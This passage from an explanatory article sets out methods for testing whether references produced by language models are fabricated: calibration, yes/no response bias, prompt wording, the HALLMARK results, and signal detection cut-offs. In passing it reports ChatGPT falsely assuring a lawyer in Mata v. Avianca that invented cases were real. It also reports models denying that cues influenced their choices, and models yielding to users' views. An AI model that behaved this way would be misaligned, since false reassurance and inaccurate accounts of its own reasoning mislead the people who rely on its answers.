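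*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), which covers four open models and one frontier model on three question sets, is more positive. The quality of the ranking didn't depend systematically on model size or subject difficulty. Comparing several candidate answers usually produced worse rankings than judging each answer separately, which is a reason to be cautious about the list in DQ3, even though seeing alternatives helped in 2022.

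These studies mostly concern scores that a model gives to an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues examined repeated sampling, which is closer to the yes rate, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the share of replies in the largest group with how often that group's answer was correct. Models with only the initial training on text were well calibrated if they answered without reasoning first. Models with further training as assistants were often overconfident.

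A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that training on preferences between replies harms calibration. The original and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version with additional preference training was not. Models were also less well calibrated on mathematics questions when they reasoned before answering, and were sometimes underconfident. The study used open-ended questions, so its results don't directly measure yes/no answers. But people who check references generally use assistants, many of which reason before they reply, and the study gives no reason to expect calibrated yes rates from them.

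None of these studies tested whether models recognise the titles of real publications. Results vary so much with the model, the task and the wording that a good result on trivia or science questions is weak evidence that a yes rate is calibrated for references. Agrawal and colleagues tested every possible cut-off instead of treating the scores as probabilities.

### From "the model says yes" to "the work exists"

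To convert a title's score into a probability that the work exists, the tester needs to know how often real and invented titles get that score, and what share of the references is fabricated. Suppose that 60% of real titles and 15% of invented ones get ten "yes" replies out of ten, a yes rate of 1. In a list of 1,000 references of which 100 are fabricated, 540 real and 15 invented titles would get this score, so 97% of the titles with it would exist. If 500 of the 1,000 were fabricated, 300 real and 75 invented titles would get the same score, and only 80% of them would exist.

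It is also a mistake to treat ten "yes" answers about a title as ten separate pieces of evidence that the work exists. Suppose the model says "yes" to each real title 95% of the time and to invented titles 60% of the time on average. If every invented title had a 60% chance of a "yes" each time, ten "yes" answers would be about 99 times as likely for a real title as for an invented one. But the average would also be 60% if the model always said "yes" to 60% of the invented titles and never to the rest. Ten "yes" answers would then be about equally likely for real and invented titles, and would provide almost no evidence that the work exists.

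Real models probably fall between these extremes, since some inventions sound more plausible than others. The average yes rate for invented titles isn't enough to locate a model between them. The tester has to ask about each control title as many times as about each reference being checked, and count how many of the invented ones reach each score.

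## How the wording biases the answer

Asking a question ten times shows how consistently a model answers, but the wording may push all ten answers the same way. A tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth is called response bias. A bias towards "yes" causes the test to miss fabricated titles, while a bias towards "no" causes it to flag real ones.

### The 2023 warning and its source

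Agrawal and colleagues warned that some chatbots have a strong bias when they get a question such as DQ1 without context. In an earlier version of the paper, they specified that the model may presume a title is real if it has no information about where the title came from.

The source they cite for this, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), is about a different subject, the order of examples in few-shot prompts. These prompts show a model several solved examples before the case it has to decide. One test tried all 24 orders of four short reviews labelled positive or negative. With some orders the models classified more than 85% of new reviews correctly, and with others about 50%, no better than guessing. The models were versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, not chatbots, and the tasks were text classification, not questions about whether something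 exists. *Order Matters* (2025), a later paper on the same effect, also describes the work as a study of example order.

One finding comes close to the claim. When an order worked badly, the model usually gave most of the reviews the same label. The layout of a prompt can therefore push a model towards one answer regardless of the content. But Lu and colleagues did not test whether a bare question has this effect or whether adding context prevents it, so their paper supports the 2023 warning only loosely.

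The study is more relevant to a tester who adds solved examples to the question, such as two real titles marked "yes" and two invented ones marked "no". The order of those examples could affect the score, and an order that works for one model may not work for another. Lu and colleagues found an order that gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest.

The results in the 2023 paper don't show whether DQ1 is biased either. On GPT-4, DQ1 separated real from invented titles better than the two templates that say where the title came from. DQ2, which presents the title as an assistant's reply, helped most with the two smaller Llama 2 models, but no method worked well on those. Agrawal and colleagues compared the templates by AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a wording raises the yes rate of every title without changing the order of the scores,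 the AUC stays the same, so DQ1 could have a strong bias towards "yes" and still come first.

### Yes or no, whatever the question

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Psychologists call this acquiescence bias, and one estimate of its size is around 10%. Since language models learn from text written by people, researchers have looked for the same bias in them and found conflicting results.

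Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) found a bias towards "yes" when they asked three variants of GPT-3 whether sentences covering eight linguistic phenomena were grammatically correct. According to the summary in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), people who did the same task did not show this bias. The models did better than chance but not well, and often gave different answers about the same sentence. They were also more accurate on grammatical sentences than on ungrammatical ones, as a "yes" bias would produce, because "yes" is the right answer for a grammatical sentence. A reference checker with the same bias would do very well on real titles and poorly on invented ones.

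Two years later, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reported a bias towards "no". They compared answers to moral dilemmas from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with those of human participants. In 404 Media's example, a person is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias contradicts itself by answering "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

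The abstract of the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* describes a preregistered study with 490 participants, in which every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" and the participants did not. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people do. Reversing the question, as in the example of the call, separates the two biases because "no" then means taking action. According to PsyPost, both biases persisted when the researchers used more naturalistic dilemmas.

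*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also concludes that models favour "no". Braun gave five models legal texts and asked about each in several ways. A neutral question offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". A yes/no version asked whether the clause was valid, and other versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. For the 3,394 English items, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times under the neutral question but answered "no" 2,145 times in the yes/no version, an increase of 70%. Across the five models, the increase ranged from 31% to 203%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

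Answering "no" to "do you disagree?" means agreeing, yet four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option. Braun takes this as evidence that the models favour the word "no" itself rather than disagreement.

The published counts allow a different interpretation. A consistent model will say "yes" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?" for each item, so half of its answers will be "yes". Calculated from the English counts, the share of "yes" answers is 49% for GPT-4o and between 60% and 65% for the other four models. By this measure, GPT-4o has almost no bias and the others favour "yes".

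The neutral question isn't a perfect baseline either. The option that became "yes" in the other versions always came first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would often choose it there. If that preference weakened in the yes/no version, the result would look like a bias towards "no". Braun's data show that the form of the question changes the answers, but the direction of the bias depends on which versions are compared.

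Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers, half "yes" and half "no". They subtracted a model's "no" answers from its "yes" answers and divided by the number of questions. An unbiased model scores 0, one that always says "yes" scores 1, and one that always says "no" scores −1. They tested 16 open models from four families on two sets of about 2,000 questions each. One set covered general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gave a sentence of context before each question, such as stating that Chao is making Yan's job easier and then asking whether Chao is helping Yan.

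When the prompt contained only the test item, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on the general knowledge questions, but three of them leaned towards "no" on the questions with context. Adding an instruction and two solved examples reduced the bias in three families. In the fourth, MPT, this turned a slight "yes" bias on general knowledge into a "no" bias. On average, models trained to follow instructions were less biased than versions without that training.

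Differences between the models probably explain part of the conflict between these studies. Dentella and colleagues tested variants of GPT-3, while Cheung and colleagues and Braun tested more recent assistants. The subject matter also differs. "No" may be the cautious answer to a moral dilemma, but there is no obvious reason it would be for a sentence about iguanas. The studies also define an unbiased answer differently. Braun compares the answers with those to another form of the question, and Bhatt and Ivanova compare them with the truth.

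Bhatt and Ivanova's results show that changing only the subject or only the prompt can reverse a model's bias. None of these experiments used questions about publication titles, so a tester can't use them to predict whether a given model will accept titles too readily or reject them too readily.

### What the question takes for granted

A question can also favour one answer through what it presupposes. "Who wrote this paper?" assumes that the paper exists. "Does this paper exist?" doesn't, but it still describes the title as a paper, and a model may treat that description as evidence that it is one. Asking whether there is a published work with a certain title avoids the problem, because it doesn't assume that anything has that title.

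DQ2 and DQ3 state where the title came from, which was meant to counter the presumption that a title is real. The 2023 results can't show whether this worked, because AUC doesn't measure bias and the two templates also add a staged conversation or other titles. A test of this effect alone would keep the question the same, add one sentence about the title's origin, and report the yes rates for real and invented titles separately.

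The clearest evidence that a leading question changes the answer comes from another of Braun's comparisons, between "do you agree" and "don't you agree". In English, all five models answered "yes" more often to "don't you agree", by about 4 to 8 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the share of "yes" answers rose from 42% to 47%.

An earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) turned neutral survey questions into leading ones with phrases such as "wouldn't you agree". Bhatt and Ivanova describe the result as slight acquiescence, whereas Braun describes it as no consistent pattern. The study used only 176 questions and older models, including Llama 2.

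"Isn't this a real paper?" is a poor question because it may nudge the model towards "yes". The answer is also hard to interpret, because "yes" to a negative question can mean either that the paper is real or that it isn't.

### Real or invented, and which option comes first

A question's polarity is whether it asks about a claim or its opposite, as in "is this reference real?" and "is this reference invented?" If a model answers consistently, its yes rates for these two questions add up to 1. Suppose a title gets a yes rate of 0.8 when the tester asks whether it is real and 0.7 when they ask whether it is invented. The total is 1.5, so the model answers "yes" too readily. If the rates are 0.2 and 0.3, it answers "no" too readily. A model with little information about a title could err either way.

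Reversing the question doesn't reveal every bias. A model that assumes every plausible title is real will answer "yes" to the original question and "no" to the reversed one, so its yes rates will add up to 1 even if the title is invented. Detecting this bias requires testing the model on titles already known to be real or invented.

Reversing the question can reveal a bias, but it doesn't identify the cause. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes/no question combines three things that could each bias the answer: the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position in the prompt. For example, if a model favours the verdict but tends to avoid the word, the two effects may cancel out and the reversed question will seem to show no bias.

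To separate these effects, Huang tested every combination of question polarity, option order and answer labels. The 1.35 million trials covered twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The largest apparent yes/no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Reversing the question made almost no difference to several of the newest models, but they favored one verdict regardless of its label or position, by up to 0.42 on Huang's measure. Asking a model to reason changed these biases but did not remove them.

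Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" could also change the answers. They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold up, because how the options were presented had influenced the answers.

The same could happen in a check of references. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) question offered "(A) True" and "(B) False", so "true" always had the first letter and position. If a tester follows that format, a model that favours option A will appear to accept more titles. The tester can swap the options in half the sessions, or alternate "answer yes or no" with "answer no or yes". This balances the effect of position, but doesn't correct for a preference for the word "yes".

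The ResearchMath-14K prompt asks whether a work is fabricated, so its published error rates may not hold for a prompt that asks whether the work exists.

Another option is to let the model answer in its own words and classify the reply afterwards. Huang did this using separate models as classifiers, and classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with an independent measure that used a graded scale instead of two options. Classifying free replies takes more work than counting one-word answers, and Huang tested the method on dilemmas, where there is no catalogue to check the answers against. For titles, the tester would still need to find out whether free replies are more accurate.

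### Asking within an earlier conversation

The best-known example of someone asking a chatbot to confirm its own references comes from the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the plaintiff, used ChatGPT for legal research, and his side submitted a filing that cited nonexistent court decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. According to his order, Schwartz had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case", referring to a supposed decision involving China Southern Airlines, and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and were available in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

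Defending the cases meant answering "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so a simple preference for either word can't explain why ChatGPT defended them both times. ChatGPT had supplied the cases itself, and its earlier claims may have influenced its replies. But the order records only this exchange, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT would have answered differently in a fresh session.

Agrawal and colleagues started every query afresh to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, so their experiments did not measure how strong that influence is.

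A model can also give way to the user's opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied when models revise a moral judgement after being given another view. Across three studies, revision depended partly on how far the new view was from the model's initial position and who it supposedly came from. The effect of the supposed source is relevant when a user tells a model that an expert or another AI system has already checked a reference.

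Wording doesn't always influence the answer in the expected direction. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* tested pairs of cues that pointed in opposite directions, and some of the significant effects went against the cue. When questioned afterwards, the models often recognised the cue but denied that it had affected their choice, including in 78% of trials where a significant effect went against the cue. Asking the model whether the wording influenced it is therefore not a useful check.

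In the same experiments, reasoning was only a partial remedy. It weakened the effect of cues such as the user's stated preference, but greatly strengthened the effect of solved examples on two of the benchmarks. A tester who adds examples to make a reasoning model's answers more consistent could make them depend more on those examples.

These two studies concern moral choices, so they can't show how much a user's opinion would change a model's answer about whether a paper exists. Still, a tester loses nothing by leaving the opinion out. Asking "I can't find this paper anywhere, does it exist?" reveals the user's suspicion to the model. Replying "are you sure?" also signals doubt, so the tester shouldn't count the answer that follows.

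If earlier claims and suggestive questions cause errors, an obvious remedy is to ask an open question in a new context. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this idea in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). In their method, a model drafts a reply, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. The version that answered each question separately worked better with open questions than with yes/no ones. In the paper's examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was correct.

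This fits the same year's result on references, where asking for the authors worked better than asking whether the title exists, but only for ChatGPT and not for GPT-4. Later studies found models that lean towards "no" and models whose bias changes with the subject, which makes a general rule against yes/no questions harder to defend.

Open questions also have a weakness, because asking who wrote a work presupposes that somebody did. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 three times who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, an invented title. Each time, it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Because the answers were consistent, the indirect query failed to detect the fabrication.

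### Four wordings for the same references

The best recent evidence on how wording affects reference checks comes from the HALLMARK benchmark. Kim and colleagues gave four models 150 of its entries, 81 faulty and 69 correct, with four different prompts. Each model received the full BibTeX entry and gave one answer per prompt at temperature 0.

The default prompt casts the model as an expert in checking citations and asks whether the entry is a real publication or a hallucinated one. It lists five things to consider, such as whether the authors are real researchers in the field and whether the year makes sense, then names and briefly defines 14 kinds of hallucination. The model must reply with a label ("valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain"), a confidence level, the kind of hallucination if there is one, and a brief reason.

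Of the other three prompts, one leaves out the 14 kinds of hallucination, another explicitly encourages the model to say that it is uncertain, and the last compresses the instructions. Each cell in the table gives the false alarm rate, followed by the detection rate for faulty entries in brackets.

| Model | Default | No list of hallucination types | Uncertainty encouraged | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
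| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.1% (90.9%) | 10.1% (74.4%) | 1.5% (66.7%) | 7.4% (75.9%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.0% (91.4%) | 42.0% (80.2%) | 25.0% (80.0%) | 21.2% (72.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.9% (97.5%) | 76.8% (93.8%) | 60.0% (87.2%) | 66.7% (88.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% (46.9%) | 8.7% (37.0%) | 8.7% (38.3%) | 10.1% (32.1%) |

The models differ greatly even when the wording is the same. With the default prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged nearly everything, including nine out of ten correct entries. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged few correct entries but missed more than half of the faulty ones.

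Changing the wording had the largest effect on GPT-5.1, whose false alarm rate fell by 36.8 percentage points when the instructions were short. Kim and colleagues say in summary that wording changed the rate by 10 to 37 points. This is right for three of the models, but Gemini's rate changed by at most 4.3 points, which is three entries in a sample with only 69 correct ones.

Some of the improvement comes from excluding every entry that a model labelled "uncertain" from the rates. With the prompt that encouraged this label, GPT-5.1 used it for 19.3% of the entries, and its false alarm rate covers only the rest. Abstention can't explain the effect of the short instructions, because with them GPT-5.1 labelled only 6% of the entries "uncertain" and its false alarm rate fell even further.

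Leaving out the list of hallucination types reduced both false alarms and detections in all four models. A prompt that describes 14 kinds of faulty entry and no correct one may bias the model towards reporting a fault. The descriptions may also help it recognise particular errors, which would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate fell by 16.5 points but its false alarm rate by only 2. The test can't separate these two effects, since removing the list removes both.

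The wording therefore affects how well a model separates faulty from correct entries, as well as how often it answers "valid" or "hallucinated". With the short instructions, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate rises from 33 to 51 points for GPT-5.1 but falls from 79 to 69 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The other wordings also changed individual verdicts. They produced a different verdict from the default prompt 17.4% of the time, or 13.6% without the changes that involved "uncertain". For GPT-5.1, the figure was 25.8%. Some of the changes for GPT-5.1 may be due to chance rather than wording. Although the temperature was set to 0, Kim and colleagues note elsewhere that the GPT-5 service samples its answers randomly whatever temperature the user requests.

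The ranking of the models was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 between prompts, where 1 means the same order. With only four models, this is the average when three prompts give the same order and the fourth swaps two neighbours. That happened for the false alarm rate, the detection rate and the F1 score, which combines detection with the precision of flags. The two models that swapped usually had similar scores, so a larger group of similar models might show more changes in rank.

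The test used full citations and a choice between labels, not repeated yes/no questions about titles, so its percentages don't apply directly to a yes rate. But it shows that the false alarm rate depends on both the model and the prompt. A tester can use a published ranking to decide which models to try, but can't take a false alarm rate from a study that used different wording.

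## Measuring the bias and choosing a cut-off

To find out how a model responds to a particular wording, the tester asks it about control titles that they already know to be real or fabricated. The tester flags a reference if its yes rate is below a cut-off, and the control titles' yes rates show how well a given cut-off would work. The cut-off's detection rate is the share of fabricated references it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of real references it flags. Both rates depend on which titles the tester chose as controls.

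### Building a set of control titles

A good set contains five kinds of title. Leaving one out can mislead the tester:

| Control titles | Where to find them | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Famous real works | Standard textbooks and highly cited papers | If the model rejects obscure works, the tester can't tell whether it lacks information about them or says "no" to everything |
| Obscure real works | Random catalogue records with few citations | The false alarm rate looks too low |
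| Recent real works | Catalogue records dated after the training cutoff | The tester doesn't notice that the model rejects new papers |
| Implausible inventions | Made up by hand | If the model accepts near-real titles, the tester can't tell whether the resemblance misled it or it says "yes" to everything |
| Near-real inventions | Real titles with one word changed | The detection rate looks too high |

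The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) shows why invented items aren't enough. Models in Google's Gemma family refused to answer its questions about medical subjects that don't exist. They also refuse to provide information about real medical subjects, so their apparently perfect detection doesn't show that they can distinguish invented subjects from real ones.

The real controls also need to include obscure works, not just famous ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared the internal activity of four Polish language models on questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each kind in each category. The activity separated famous names from invented ones with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00, but it separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well. If the test had used only famous and invented names, the signal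 would have seemed to detect invented names when it actually tracked familiarity. Yes/no answers may also track how familiar a work is rather than whether it exists.

Real works published after the model's training cutoff help to separate familiarity from the look of a title, because the model can't have seen them in training. If it accepts their titles more often than invented ones, the wording of the two groups must differ in some way. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) recommends using such works because popularity, existence and word form are otherwise hard to tell apart. The tester should report the results for these works separately, since references that recent need a catalogue check anyway.

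Superficial differences between real and invented controls can also distort the result. In Brzezinka's set, the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on how the model split words into tokens. Real and invented titles should therefore have similar lengths, and the same share of each should have subtitles.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) adds real items that sound invented. Its questions about capital cities include the fictional countries Norlandia and Karvistan and the real country Vanuatu. The equivalent for references is a real paper with a jokey or clumsy title.

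To make a near-real title, the tester could change "Molecules" to "Proteins" in *ATOM3D: Tasks on Molecules in Three Dimensions*, then search for the new title in case somebody has used it. Models also invent plausible titles that are less similar to real ones. Agrawal and colleagues found that direct queries sometimes missed invented surveys and book chapters. The most realistic controls are therefore titles that models have made up. The tester can ask several models for references in the relevant field and keep the titles that no catalogue lists.

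The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of famous and obscure works. Suppose a cut-off flags 2% of famous works and 30% of obscure ones. A control set with equal numbers of each gives a false alarm rate of 16%, but in a reference list where nine out of ten works are obscure, the rate would be about 27%. It is safer to calculate a separate rate for each kind of title and weight the rates to match the list.

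A small set of real titles gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If a cut-off flags 8 of 50 real titles, the rate is 16%, with a 95% interval of 8–29%. If it flags 32 of 200, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 12–22%. Confirming a very low rate requires a large set. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 real titles with no false alarms.

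### Separating bias from the ability to discriminate

Suppose a tester tries two templates on the control titles. With template A, the model answers "yes" for 95% of real titles and 60% of invented ones. With template B, it answers "yes" for 70% and 20%. If the tester asks once per title and flags every "no", A catches 40% of the invented titles and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, while B catches 80% and wrongly flags 30%. On a control set that is half real and half invented, A is correct 67.5% of the time and B 75%, so B looks better.

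Signal detection theory shows that nearly all of this difference is bias. The theory assumes that each title produces some amount of evidence, such as familiarity, and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Real titles produce more evidence on average than fabricated ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d prime") and measures how well the model tells them apart. The criterion, c, measures bias. It is 0 if it lies midway between the two averages, negative if the model answers "yes" too readily, and positive if the model answers "no" too readily.

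Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both. If *R* is the share of real titles that get a "yes" and *I* is the share of invented ones:

d' = z(*R*) − z(*I*)

c = −½ [z(*R*) + z(*I*)]

The function z (NORM.S.INV in Excel) converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For template A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.60) is 0.253. For template B, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842.

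| Template | "Yes" to real titles | "Yes" to invented titles | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| B | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Templates A and B distinguish real from invented titles almost equally well, but A has a strong bias towards "yes" and B a slight one towards "no". Textbooks call *I* the false alarm rate because they count a "yes" to an invented title as a false alarm, but here a false alarm is a real title that the tester flags.

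The tester can't change the model's criterion, but they can ask about each title repeatedly and choose a different cut-off for each template. A single answer per title leaves no cut-off to adjust. If half of the variation in the evidence comes from differences between titles and half from chance differences between sessions, a title with a yes rate of 0.5 under template B would have a rate of about 0.94 under template A. Flagging titles below 0.94 with A would therefore have nearly the same effect as flagging those below 0.5 with B. With ten answers per title, this correction is incomplete because the only possible scores near 0.94 are 0.9 and 1, and many titles will tie at 1.

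Kim and colleagues tested four HALLMARK wordings. The same calculation shows that switching from the default prompt to short instructions mostly changed GPT-5.1's bias. Its criterion for accepting an entry fell from 0.78 to −0.11, while d' rose only from 1.16 to 1.38. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate grew from 33 to 51 percentage points, which suggests a larger improvement than d' does. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, d' fell from 2.51 to 2.15. With only 150 entries, either change in d' could be due to chance.

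A strong bias can also hide a useful ranking. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. With every prompt, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90, so a different cut-off could have recovered some of the missed ones. GPT-5.4-mini's AUCs were 0.20 to 0.34, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A new cut-off can't fix that, because the ranking is the wrong way round.

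In a psychology study, *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people how familiar they were with 150 names, events, products and other items, 30 of which did not exist. Some earlier researchers had scored only the invented items. Paulhus and colleagues argue that this discards information, because people who exaggerate do so about real items too. They used d' to measure knowledge and c to measure exaggeration. A tester who looks only at how often a model accepts invented titles discards information in the same way.

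The formulas fail if a proportion is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. One correction adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers in each group and 1 to the number of titles. If all 50 real titles get a "yes", *R* becomes 50.5/51, or 0.99. Stanislaw and Todorov note that advocates of this correction recommend using it even when no proportion is extreme. They add that the most common remedy, which may work less well, changes only the extreme proportions. It replaces 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of titles in the group.

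A more serious problem is that d' is independent of bias only if the evidence has a normal distribution with the same spread for real and invented titles. The tester can't check this from a single pair of proportions, but can use repeated answers to calculate *R* and *I* at several cut-offs and plot z(*R*) against z(*I*). If the spreads are equal, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for three small open models that answered factual questions. The evidence was the probability that a model gave to its own answer, so yes rates may behave differently. Still, the results show that the assumption can be misleading. Using a version of d' that allows for unequal spreads, Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better than Llama 3, with 1.97 against 1.39 on one set of questions. But Llama 3 has the higher AUC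 on the same test, with 0.77 against 0.71, and Cacioli warns that the Mistral estimate is unreliable. When d' and AUC disagree, AUC is the safer guide because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions.

Both bias and discrimination can change with the settings. In Cacioli's experiments, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion and increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same formulas to refusals of unsafe requests and found that system prompts affected bias more than discrimination. A tester who changes the temperature or the system prompt should therefore run the control titles again.

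### Asking the question both ways

Asking "is it real?" and "is it invented?" in separate sessions can help the tester detect a bias and correct for it. For example, a title might get yes rates of 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

To correct for the bias, the tester can convert the second result into a score for being real, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and average it with 0.8 to get 0.6. The correction works if the bias raises both yes rates by the same amount. If *p* is the unbiased score and *b* is the bias, then *p* + *b* = 0.8 and (1 − *p*) + *b* = 0.6, which gives *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2.

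The two yes rates can't show whether the bias is equal in both questions. The unbiased score is 0.4 if all of the bias is in the first question and 0.8 if all of it is in the second. The average of 0.6 is just the midpoint between these possibilities.

Control titles can test the assumption. The tester calculates c separately for each question, remembering that "yes" is the right answer for invented titles when the question is "is it invented?" Suppose the model answers "is it real?" as it did with template A, with "yes" to 95% of real titles and 60% of invented ones. These are two possible results for the reversed question:

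| "Is it invented?" | "Yes" to real titles | "Yes" to invented titles | c | Average score, real titles | Average score, invented titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours the word "yes" | 60% | 95% | −0.95 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| The model favours the verdict "real" | 5% | 40% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

If the model is biased towards the word "yes", c is the same for both questions, so averaging removes the bias and puts the two groups at equal distances from 0.5. If it is biased towards the verdict "real", the two yes rates add up to exactly 1 for each group and averaging changes nothing. Invented titles still score 0.60 on average, so the tester has to raise the cut-off to account for the bias.

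Paulhus and colleagues used a similar check in a preliminary study with 44 students. They reversed the rating scale for one of the ten subject areas, and scores for that area correlated with those for the other areas as before. They concluded that the students were not simply agreeing with everything.

For a single title, a sum of 1.4 is weak evidence of bias. With ten answers to each question, its standard error is 0.2, so the sum is only two standard errors from 1. The average over many control titles gives a better estimate. Equal bias is also impossible for some titles, since a yes rate of 0.95 can't rise by 0.2. The tester should therefore use the control titles to choose a cut-off for the corrected score.

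Averaging over different templates, as in the 2023 study, involves the same assumption. It reduces noise and partly cancels opposite biases, but any bias that all the templates share will remain. For templates A and B, the averages are 0.83 for real titles and 0.40 for invented ones, so there is still a bias towards "yes". If one template gives nearly every title a score between 0.9 and 1, the ranking of the averages will depend mostly on the other templates.

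To check whether averaging across templates helps, the tester should compare it with the best single template on the control titles, using the same total number of questions for both. Thirty answers from one good template may be more useful than ten from each of three.

### Ranking titles and choosing a cut-off

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the tester's choices by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Suppose four real control titles have yes rates of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.6, and four invented ones have yes rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

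| Flag titles with a yes rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| below 0.8 | 75% | 25% |
| below 1 | 75% | 50% |
| of any value | 100% | 100% |

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises all the cut-offs in one number. It equals the chance that a random real title scores higher than a random invented one, with ties counting as half. The eight titles form 16 pairs of one real and one invented title. The real title scores higher in 11 of them, and two are ties, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. If the assumptions behind d' hold, the tester can also calculate the AUC by dividing d' by √2 and applying the inverse of z. This gives 0.84 for template A and 0.83 for template B.

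Ranking titles doesn't require calibrated scores, because only the order of the scores matters. Calibration matters when somebody reads a score as a probability, for instance by telling an author that a reference has a 90% chance of being real. But calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. In a list where 98% of the references are real, a model that gave every title a score of 0.98 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't separate the real references from the fabricated ones.

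A probability calculated from the control titles also has to be recalculated for each reference list, because it depends on the share of fabricated references in that list.

The AUC doesn't determine which cut-off to use. A common rule is to choose the cut-off that maximises Youden's index, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. In the example, cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8 both give a difference of 50 points. Flagging titles below 0.5 catches half of the inventions with no false alarms, while flagging those below 0.8 catches three-quarters of them but also flags a quarter of the real works.

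A better rule accounts for how bad each mistake is. If publishing a fabricated reference would be 50 times as bad as looking up a real one unnecessarily, the tester should look up every reference with more than a 1 in 51 (about 2%) chance of being fabricated. Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting a fabricated reference is worse than rejecting a real one in many applications, but they don't give a ratio.

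Which cut-off works best on a small control set depends partly on chance, so the tester should choose the cut-off using half of the control titles and measure its detection and false alarm rates on the other half.

### How the base rate changes the result

Suppose the chosen cut-off has a detection rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.15. How many of its flags are correct depends on the base rate, the share of fabricated references among all those checked. Agrawal and colleagues found that 46.8% of the titles GPT-4 generated in 2023 were fabricated. For 1,000 references at that rate, and at a base rate of 2%, the results are:

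| | 46.8% fabricated | 2% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references flagged | 421 | 18 |
| Real references flagged | 80 | 147 |
| Fabricated references kept | 47 | 2 |
| Real references kept | 452 | 833 |
| Precision of flags | 84% | 11% |
| Fabricated share of those kept | 9% | 0.2% |

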